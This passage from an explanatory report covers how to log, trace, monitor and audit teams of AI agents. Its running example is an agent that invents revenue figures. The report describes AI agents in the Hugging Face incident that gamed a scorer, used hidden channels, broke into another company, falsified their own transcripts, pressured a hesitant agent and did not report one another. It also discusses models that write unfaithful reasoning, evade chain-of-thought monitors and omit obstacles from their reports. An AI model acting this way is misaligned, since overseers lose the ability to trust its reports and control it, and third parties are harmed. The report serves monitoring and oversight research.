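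The links are easy to leave out, but they also let a reader trace an error forward to the work that relied on it. If agent 7's figures are bad and agent 3 converted them into dollars, the reader can follow the links to see that agent 3's output is bad too.

The people who investigated a large incident at OpenAI in July 2026 had trouble establishing agents' identities and the times of their actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from transcripts, each of which held the actions and reasoning of one agent. The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate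 was about nine hours off. Software could easily have stored the exact times.

The agents in that incident chose their own names and could post messages without logging in, so any agent could write under any name. Until their last visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, but it was an agent. The agents got confused as well. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. In an ordinary team, the software should attach the sender's identity to each message so that agents don't have to.

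### What the log shows about agent 7

A short program can detect the 100 blank pages in agent 7's log without a language model, by adding up how much text each agent has received. If nine agents have received millions of characters and agent 7 has received none, agent 7 can't have taken its figures from the filings. The program could raise an alarm after the third blank page, long before agent 7 writes its report.

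Some faults need a slightly better check. Suppose the reader returns only the cover page of each filing. The total is no longer zero, but a program can still search the returned text for the figure the agent wrote down. If the agent wrote down revenue of 4,200 and that figure isn't in the text, the agent got it from somewhere else. This check will produce false alarms, for example when the filing gives revenue as "4.2 billion" and the agent correctly converts it to millions. It will also miss a figure the agent copied from the wrong year.

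If a tool misreads a 3 in a filing as an 8, the agent will copy the 8. Checking the agent's work against the log won't reveal the error, because the log shows what the tool returned. Someone has to open the filing to catch the mistake.

### Where to keep the record, and what it costs

The agent should not be able to change its own record. Some of OpenAI's agents noticed that they could edit or delete the logs in their own workspace, though the investigators later read different copies. Having the software send each entry to separate storage immediately is safer, and it also protects the record when something crashes. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read were missing a little activity, partly because restarts had wiped it. Numbering the entries would at least make such gaps visible.

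A full record is cheap to store. If the text of a filing takes up half a megabyte, a full record of 1,000 filings takes up about half a gigabyte. But at roughly four characters per token, that is about 125 million tokens, so a monitor that read everything would process about as much text as the ten agents did. It makes more sense to run simple rules over the whole record and have a model or a person read only the parts the rules flag.

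Recording also creates a confidentiality risk. The record copies whatever the agents have seen, which may include client data and passwords, so it needs its own access limits and a deletion date.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

The coordinator traces a wrong figure back to the earliest step that would have prevented the failure if it had gone differently. From row 612 of the table, it follows the link to agent 7's record and then to the call behind that record, where it finds that the file reader returned a blank page. That result is the earliest such step, but agent 7 could also have prevented the error by leaving the record empty, so the coordinator has two things to fix.

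The coordinator can find where an error entered a long chain without checking every step. Suppose a piece of data passes through 100 steps and, once wrong, stays wrong. The coordinator first checks the output of step 50. If it is correct, the error entered in the second half of the chain, and otherwise in the first. By halving the range each time, the coordinator finds the faulty step in at most seven checks. The method fails if a later agent corrects the error and another reintroduces it.

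Sometimes the trail leads to no agent at all. With the mix-up over thousands and millions, it ends at the coordinator's own prompt.

Language models did poorly when researchers first tested them on this kind of tracing. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 agent teams. Annotators had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Even the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not good enough for practical use. Both are now old, and current models may well do better.

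Newer models can at least find which agent wrote a message. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol search the agents' transcripts for the author of each. It found the exact action behind 93 messages, and probably the right agent for six more. This is easier than Who&When because the agent has a piece of text to match. Deciding which of several actions caused a failure takes judgment, and the same investigation gives reasons to doubt the model's judgment.

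Traces also have to record who gave each agent its work. In a sample of 30 agents from the incident, nine had at some point received an assignment that came, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. Their original instructions would not have shown this.

### From single actions to whole sequences

Many safety controls check one action at a time and decide whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this was not enough for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. In some cases each step looked acceptable by itself, but together the steps led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model while working on better safeguards.

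One monitor reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The same idea applies to agent 7, because 100 blank pages followed by 100 complete records stand out in a way that a single blank page does not.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The post gives no counts, so readers can't calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a nuisance.

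A monitor like this still follows only one agent. Ten agents might each download filings at a permitted speed and together overload the server. On July 4, the combined activity of many agents took down an internal service at OpenAI.

The coordinator has to read the agents' messages together and compare them with the plan to see what the team is doing. In the filings job, for example, agents 4 and 7 have no reason to write to each other. If agent 4 asks agent 7, "Are your pages blank too?", the message is harmless, but the coordinator would want to see it. A monitor can also look for handoffs where the sender and receiver use different units, or for a warning that nobody answered.

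All of this assumes that the agents use channels that somebody records. On July 20, 2026, the same day it published its post about long-running models, OpenAI worked out that a large group of its agents had been communicating through a channel nobody had given them and had broken into another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in an isolated environment.

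The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible, which they hadn't intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The trouble had begun two months earlier. The table follows the dates in that post and in OpenAI's longer technical report.

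| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file | – |
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes and gained internet access they weren't supposed to have | An internal team saw signs of both |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test used an improvised message board | An alert led staff to the board, but they advised that the test didn't have to stop |
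| July 4–7 | Heavy activity crashed the service that held the board | Staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and the tests resumed |
| July 8 | Agents set up new boards | – |
| July 10–13 | Agents found Hugging Face logins and attacked the company | – |
| July 13–19 | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert on July 19 started an investigation |
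| July 20–21 | – | OpenAI made the connection, informed Hugging Face and went public |

Wijk and colleagues focused on the week of July 7. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Judging by the transcripts, about 90% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

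The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent with a large remaining budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, with mixed success. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the others.

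Most of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and received full marks. But they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't solved its task properly, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

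About 700 agents took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack gathered pace on July 11 joined it. They got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, six days before OpenAI's own alert.

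Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a human about such behaviour, and none in which it tried to. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, or that they had nobody to report to. A dedicated tool for reporting failure made agents more candid about a broken file reader, so it might be worth giving them a similar one for reporting on each other, although those experiments didn't test this.

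### Messages outside the intended channels

OpenAI provides a collaboration tool for agents that are supposed to work together. A monitor that read every message in that tool would have missed the board. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of training on teamwork, and found that it became more common during one training run.

OpenAI also points out that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. The problem in July was that agents with different tasks were pooling their results when they should have been working alone. To recognise this, a monitor needs the messages and a list of which agents may talk to each other, and about what.

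Agents can leave each other messages in any service that several of them can read and write to, so the action record should include the logs of these services. These logs can be very large. The store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, about 1.2 million of which were messages or fragments of files.

Information without a recorded source is another sign of a hidden channel. If an agent uses a result that appears nowhere in its instructions, tool results or approved messages, it worked the result out, guessed it or received it by a route that nobody is watching. Checking each result for a recorded source would also catch agent 7's invented figures.

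Someone has to understand the agents' messages as well as find them. The agents wrote in terse jargon, and their messages made little sense without the surrounding events. Wijk and colleagues could sort about 93% of the board's entries by type with simple text patterns, mostly because the great majority were pieces of files. Interpreting meaning was harder. Their AI classifier was so unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs that they merged the two categories.

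A message can also change what an agent is working on. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because it recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorized. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. A coordinator that knows only the tasks it assigned can't tell when an agent has taken a new task from another agent.

People at OpenAI had seen the board twice before July, but the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not realize that it existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Better logging would not have solved this part of the problem, because someone who understood what the agents were doing also needed the authority to stop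 the tests.

### Falsified records

In the Hugging Face incident, some agents put false entries into their own action records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, with entries that did not match what had happened.

The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they wanted to fool a scorer they imagined, and there were only rare, weak signs that they intended to deceive people. The investigators also found no agent that had managed to remove or rewrite earlier entries. Still, the 7% figure is probably too low, because the first search for deception missed the falsified entries, and a later search specifically for them missed some that the investigators already knew about. At least 20% of the agents had expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

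The best protection is a second record that a different system keeps, because an agent would have to change both records to hide something. In the filings example, the server that stores the filings can log every file it sends. If agent 7's log lists 100 opened filings and the server's log lists 60, the coordinator knows that one of the logs is wrong, even if it can't yet tell which.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators traced messages on the board back to their authors and found that most of the activity was missing from this set. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a bit over 90%. Without the board as a second record, the investigators could easily have mistaken a minority of the activity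 for most of it.

A coordinator can run the same test on a small scale by picking ten entries from the file server's log and looking for each in the agents' logs.

### How three people investigated 1,200 agents

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice as questions remained. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. Their picture of events kept changing, and Cotra says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that they learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves.

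The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed subagents. Twelve searches covered the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn a human. OpenAI provided the model time free of charge, and the investigators estimate that it was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

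The investigators were now coordinating a large team of agents, and they ran into the usual problems. Their agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Spot checks were difficult because a short extract was hard to understand without its context.

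The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent gave an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have caught one. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

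The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without access to the model, the investigators also couldn't run the same agents on solvable tasks to see whether the agents still went looking for a message board.

These limits affect some findings more than others. The group's existence and rough size are well established, because the messages exist and the investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample to their authors. The number of attackers is less certain because it depends on an AI classifier. Claims that something did not happen, such as subtler tampering, are the least certain because they rely on searches by analysts that had already missed things.

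### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one it had asked them to add. The agreement excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI's technical report claims that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the investigators' terms did not let them assess this claim.

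OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

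Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is Greenblatt's colleague, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considers the break-in at OpenAI more revealing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI employee, rejects the argument that trade secrets prevent fuller access, because outside assessors can examine nuclear and aviation systems whose makers also have secrets. METR itself wants more access than it received. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

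OpenAI replies that it invited the researchers in and supported publication. It did give them more data each time they returned, and they praised its staff for answering questions openly. The criticism of the scope seems stronger than any criticism of the findings. Nothing suggests that the published account is false, but readers can't learn from it whether OpenAI would now catch a similar group sooner.

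In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

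## Reading agents' reasoning and internal activity

Agent 7's log shows that the file reader returned a blank page and that the agent then entered a revenue of 4,200. It doesn't show whether the agent noticed the blank page, or whether it guessed the figure or remembered it from training. The agent's chain of thought and its model's internal activity (its activations) can help answer these questions.

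### Notes the agent writes for itself

An agent writes its chain of thought to get the task done, much as a person does long division on paper. A model often has to write down intermediate results to solve a hard problem, because its later steps build on them. Unlike its reply to the coordinator, the agent doesn't write these notes to inform a reader, so they may include details that the reply omits. For example, Agent 7 might reason "Page is blank, use a typical figure for a retailer" and then reply "Batch complete".

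Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and they warn that later decisions about how to build models could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

The monitor is usually a second language model. Software gives it the agent's task and reasoning, and often the agent's actions, with a question such as "Did the agent enter a figure it had not found in the filing?" If the monitor answers yes, the software alerts a person or stops the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring for all work in which Astra uses tools, and says it takes significant computing power.

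Reading an agent's reasoning is most useful when its actions have several possible explanations. If an agent does badly on a task, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Similarly, agent 7's log would look the same whether it had overlooked the blank pages or decided to hide them.

### What the notes leave out

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure whether a person can follow a chain of thought (legibility) and whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). They had a language model score both, and checked the scorer by deliberately damaging some chains of thought. Chains of thought from 2025 frontier models scored well when the models worked on hard benchmarks, but Emmons and colleagues note that this is little evidence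 about a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning it gives a different basis for an answer than the one the model used. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, researchers added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications and left out the hint.

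Both models are old, and the measure is strict. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape a model's written steps even when the steps never mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. A monitor might therefore find traces of an influence that the model doesn't mention.

### Testing what a monitor can learn

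OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) uses three kinds of test to see whether a monitor can work out what a model did. One model performs a task, a second model answers a question about it, and the researchers compare the answer with what they know to be true.

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to work out | A version for the filings job |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change the researchers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer | The prompt includes last year's revenue. Did the agent lean on it? |
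| Process | Which steps the model took, on tasks with few valid routes | Did the agent convert the figure from euros? |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has some property that researchers can measure | Did the agent invent the figure? |

The intervention tests only make sense if the change had an effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a later paper that uses the same score, leaves out cases where the change altered fewer than 5% of the answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also spells out the score, which has the unwieldy name g-mean². It is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of sound cases it leaves alone:

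g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

The monitor from the earlier example, with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, would score 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything never misses but scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common failures are, which makes it good for comparing monitors. But the flags from a monitor that scores 0.76 can be mostly correct when agent 7 has invented 100 records and mostly false when it has invented ten.

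Guan and colleagues found that monitors did substantially better when they could read an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also generally helped. OpenAI found the same pattern when it repeated the tests on Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

A more recent test had the opposite result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.

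The drop is too large to dismiss, though OpenAI hasn't published the number of records, the false alarm rates or an explanation. Even without the false alarm rates, it's clear that a monitor that misses 51% can't score above 0.49. The reasoning could have helped overall only if the monitor had wrongly flagged about 40% of the sound records when it saw only the actions. A fluent justification may have kept the monitor from raising an alarm it would otherwise have raised. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

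A coordinator can guard against this by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning, and looking into any record that either run flags. On AISI's records, that would have kept the miss rate at 19% or lower, but it would also have cost more and produced at least as many false alarms as either run alone.

Results from tests may not carry over to ordinary work either. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions studied.

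### Confessions compared with reasoning

A monitor can also read a confession, a separate report that OpenAI trained a model to write about its own conduct. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the model's confession, with or without its reasoning, and scored the monitor on Guan and colleagues' tests. In many cases the monitor did worse with a confession than with the reasoning, but in some cases the confession raised its score.

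The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions because the model had learned to confess to wrongdoing, while many of the tests concern whether a hint or bias influenced an answer, which isn't wrongdoing. Barak and colleagues call the comparison a first attempt and suggest that tests in which models cheat could be much more suitable.

They see reasoning and confessions as complementary. Reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession follows a fixed structure. But a model can write a confession even when it has written no reasoning, which has become more important as models write less reasoning.

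### Newer models are harder to monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also considered Astra better aligned, meaning less likely to break safety and security restrictions.

The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or nothing, and left out the evidence a monitor needed. When the two models' reasoning was similar in length, the gap mostly closed, but not in every test. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more plainly wrote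 that it was bypassing a constraint.

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that improvement reflected a real difference between the models. For instance, Astra's final answers to the same health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In other tests, OpenAI attributed the difference to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. When monitors saw both reasoning and actions, Astra was still generally harder to monitor than Sol.

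One reason for the decline is that Astra can do more without writing anything down. AISI estimates this ability by the time that strong competition students would need for the hardest maths problems a model can solve with no written steps. The system card gives 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. AISI's report of December 2026 puts Astra at about 40 minutes and the best earlier model at about 6, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. (AISI cautioned in September that its estimate might be too high if Astra had met some of the problems in training.)

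Reading a revenue figure off a page takes a person a few seconds, so agent 7 can copy or invent one without writing any reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring may therefore provide the least evidence on routine jobs like this.

Models have also gained control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that they had very little. By September, Astra followed instructions about the style or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of cases at one typical length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but this was much harder when the monitors had access to its actions as well as its reasoning.

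The causes are not settled. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links models' ability to work without written reasoning to better text prediction and some changes in architecture. It links models' control over their reasoning to reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. Both abilities measure monitorability only indirectly, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

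Astra's looped architecture has also drawn criticism. The model passes its activations through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation between written words. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

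In AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, in November. Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, and both models are more likely to omit known obstacles when they report on their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes these findings and argues that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most.

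That seems right for an agent determined to hide something, but most of the failures in this report are more ordinary. An agent with no reason to hide a blank page may mention it in its reasoning, and a monitor that detects this is useful even if a more devious agent could evade it.

### Reasoning inside a team

Guan and colleagues' tests pair one working model with one monitor. In a team, a subordinate agent usually sends back a final message and keeps its reasoning in its own thread. The tests don't show how well a monitor does when it can read the coordinator's reasoning but gets only summaries from the other agents.

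It will probably do badly. Suppose agent 3 converts agent 7's figures into dollars, and the figures were already wrong when agent 3 received them. Agent 3's reasoning ("4,200 million euros at this rate is...") would be open, complete and correct, so a monitor that read only that reasoning would have nothing to flag. The coordinator's reasoning would look just as sound if it had accepted ten reports of "batch complete".

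The software should therefore save every agent's reasoning next to its actions, with the same identity and time stamps. A monitor can then trace a figure back through the agents that handled it and read each agent's reasoning. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could work out why agents acted as they did partly because each transcript contained both reasoning and actions.

### Probes

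If an agent writes no reasoning, its activations may still contain what a coordinator wants to know. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one thing. At a given moment a model's activations form a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold:

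score = w · h + b

A developer could build a probe for guessed figures by having a model fill in thousands of records, half from readable filings and half from blank ones. The developer knows the model must have made up the figures for the blank filings, so a training program can find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

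In the experiment by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues described earlier, a probe detected what asking the model did not reveal. Early in the model's training, the probe nearly always found the altered sentence, while the model's own answers were no better than chance.

But the researchers had put that signal there themselves, and an ordinary guess may produce a weaker one. The probe for guessed figures might also detect blank pages rather than guesses, because every guess in its training data followed a blank page. It would then miss an agent that guessed after reading a confusing page. To test for this, the developer would try the probe on new filings and other kinds of guesses, and compare it with a classifier that uses only the text. If that classifier does as well, the developer doesn't need to read activations.

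### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, they had trained a model to play Taboo by leading the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

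Training on a wider range of tasks made the oracles better, including on questions unlike those in their training. In principle, a coordinator could ask an oracle an unplanned question, such as "Did the agent find this figure in the document?" In the audits of models with hidden habits, a tool that described activations in words helped a lot with one model, but such tools helped little with others.

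It is hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. Activations carry a good deal of information about the surrounding text, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. Asked about agent 7, an oracle might correctly answer that the page was blank, but the coordinator could have read that in the log for much less money. The oracle is worth paying for only if it can tell the coordinator something that isn't in the text, such as whether the agent was guessing.

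Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a more mathematical approach. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the last layer determines which word it writes next. The researchers wanted to know which words the activations in an earlier layer made the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. They measured how small changes in that layer affected the last one, and averaged the effect over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

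J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(earlier layer)

J is a Jacobian, a table of numbers that translates activations from the earlier layer into the terms of the last one. The model's final step then turns the translation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and its output is a list of words ranked by score. Averaging over many prompts picks out ideas the model is generally ready to put into words, not just what one prompt led it to write.

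Some of the examples are close to what a coordinator would want. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also showed the model detecting a bug in code it was reading, and treating suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions. A coordinator should still be careful with "done", because it suggests that the model is treating its task as finished, and agent 7 might well do that after inventing 100 records.

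To check that the words reflected something the model used, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the matching patterns. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, removing patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" made the model behave badly where it had not before. These effects are stronger evidence than a plausible list of words would be.

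The lens works with words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, although extensions handle longer phrases, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Anthropic also notes that models recall simple facts without using these patterns, so if agent 7 filled in a famous company's revenue from memory, the lens might show nothing unusual.

### Who can use these tools

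Most companies that use commercial models can't read the models' activations, because they only exchange text with the provider and the activations stay on the provider's computers. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can read everything, but it needs the hardware and the specialists, and it may have to give up a stronger commercial model. The website Neuronpedia publishes Jacobian lens readings for some open models.

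Written reasoning is easier to share, but providers restrict it too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing but had no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. According to Exame, OpenAI also temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A customer that sees only a summary still has to rely on a report of the reasoning.

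### What these sources would show about agent 7

None of these experiments used an agent with a broken file reader, so the table gives what the findings would lead one to expect.

| Source | If agent 7 noticed the blank pages | If it filled in figures without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Perhaps "page is blank, estimate instead", perhaps nothing | A routine note such as "revenue 4,200", or nothing |
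| Probe for guessed figures | Probably an alarm | Possibly an alarm, if guessing leaves a similar pattern |
| Activation oracle | Probably an answer that the page was blank | Perhaps the same answer, reconstructed from the text |
| Jacobian lens | Perhaps words such as "blank" or "missing" | Perhaps only words about money and companies |

Checking the character count in the log would reveal the fault sooner and with less effort than reading the agent's reasoning or internal activity. Reading them is more useful afterwards, when the coordinator wants to know why the agent reported success. A note about a blank page would show that the agent had noticed the fault. Even if there is no such note, the agent may have noticed the fault and not written it down.

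These tools also help little when an agent makes an honest mistake. If an agent copies the revenue for the wrong year, its reasoning may be clear and its activations may show no sign of guessing. The coordinator would have to compare the figure with the filing.

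## Auditing the results

An audit, such as comparing a figure with the filing, can catch agent 7's invented figures whether the agent hid the blank pages or never noticed them. Audits don't depend on the agent being candid, but someone has to redo part of the work.

### Five ways to check a result

| Type of audit | In the filings job | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | A program checks that revenue is within, say, three times last year's figure | Almost nothing once someone has written it | Plausible inventions |
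| Recomputation | A separate program extracts the figures again, using a different file reader | About as much as the first extraction | Mistakes that both methods share |
| Comparison with the source | A person opens the filing and looks up the figure | A few minutes per record | Misprints in the filing, and errors in records nobody opened |
| Second agent | Another agent reads each filing and judges the record | Roughly as much computing as the first agent used | Mistakes that both models tend to make |
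| Expert review | An accountant decides whether the table is fit for its purpose | The most, in hours of skilled work | Faults that take longer to find than the expert has |

The automatic test is the only one a coordinator can run on everything without worrying about the resources it uses. Agent 7 would probably pass it, but the test would easily catch the mix-up between thousands and millions.

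Recomputation works only if the second method is really different, starting with the file reader. Even with a working reader, both programs might produce the same wrong table by including revenue from a business the company has since sold, because the instructions didn't mention it.

In other jobs, the source is something in the outside world. If an agent has booked a flight, the coordinator can look up the booking with the airline, which is better evidence than a confirmation the agent has pasted into its report.

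### How many records to check

Opening all 1,000 filings at three minutes each would take 50 hours, so the coordinator will probably check a random sample. If a share p of the records is wrong, each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a sound record. The chance that n checks find at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

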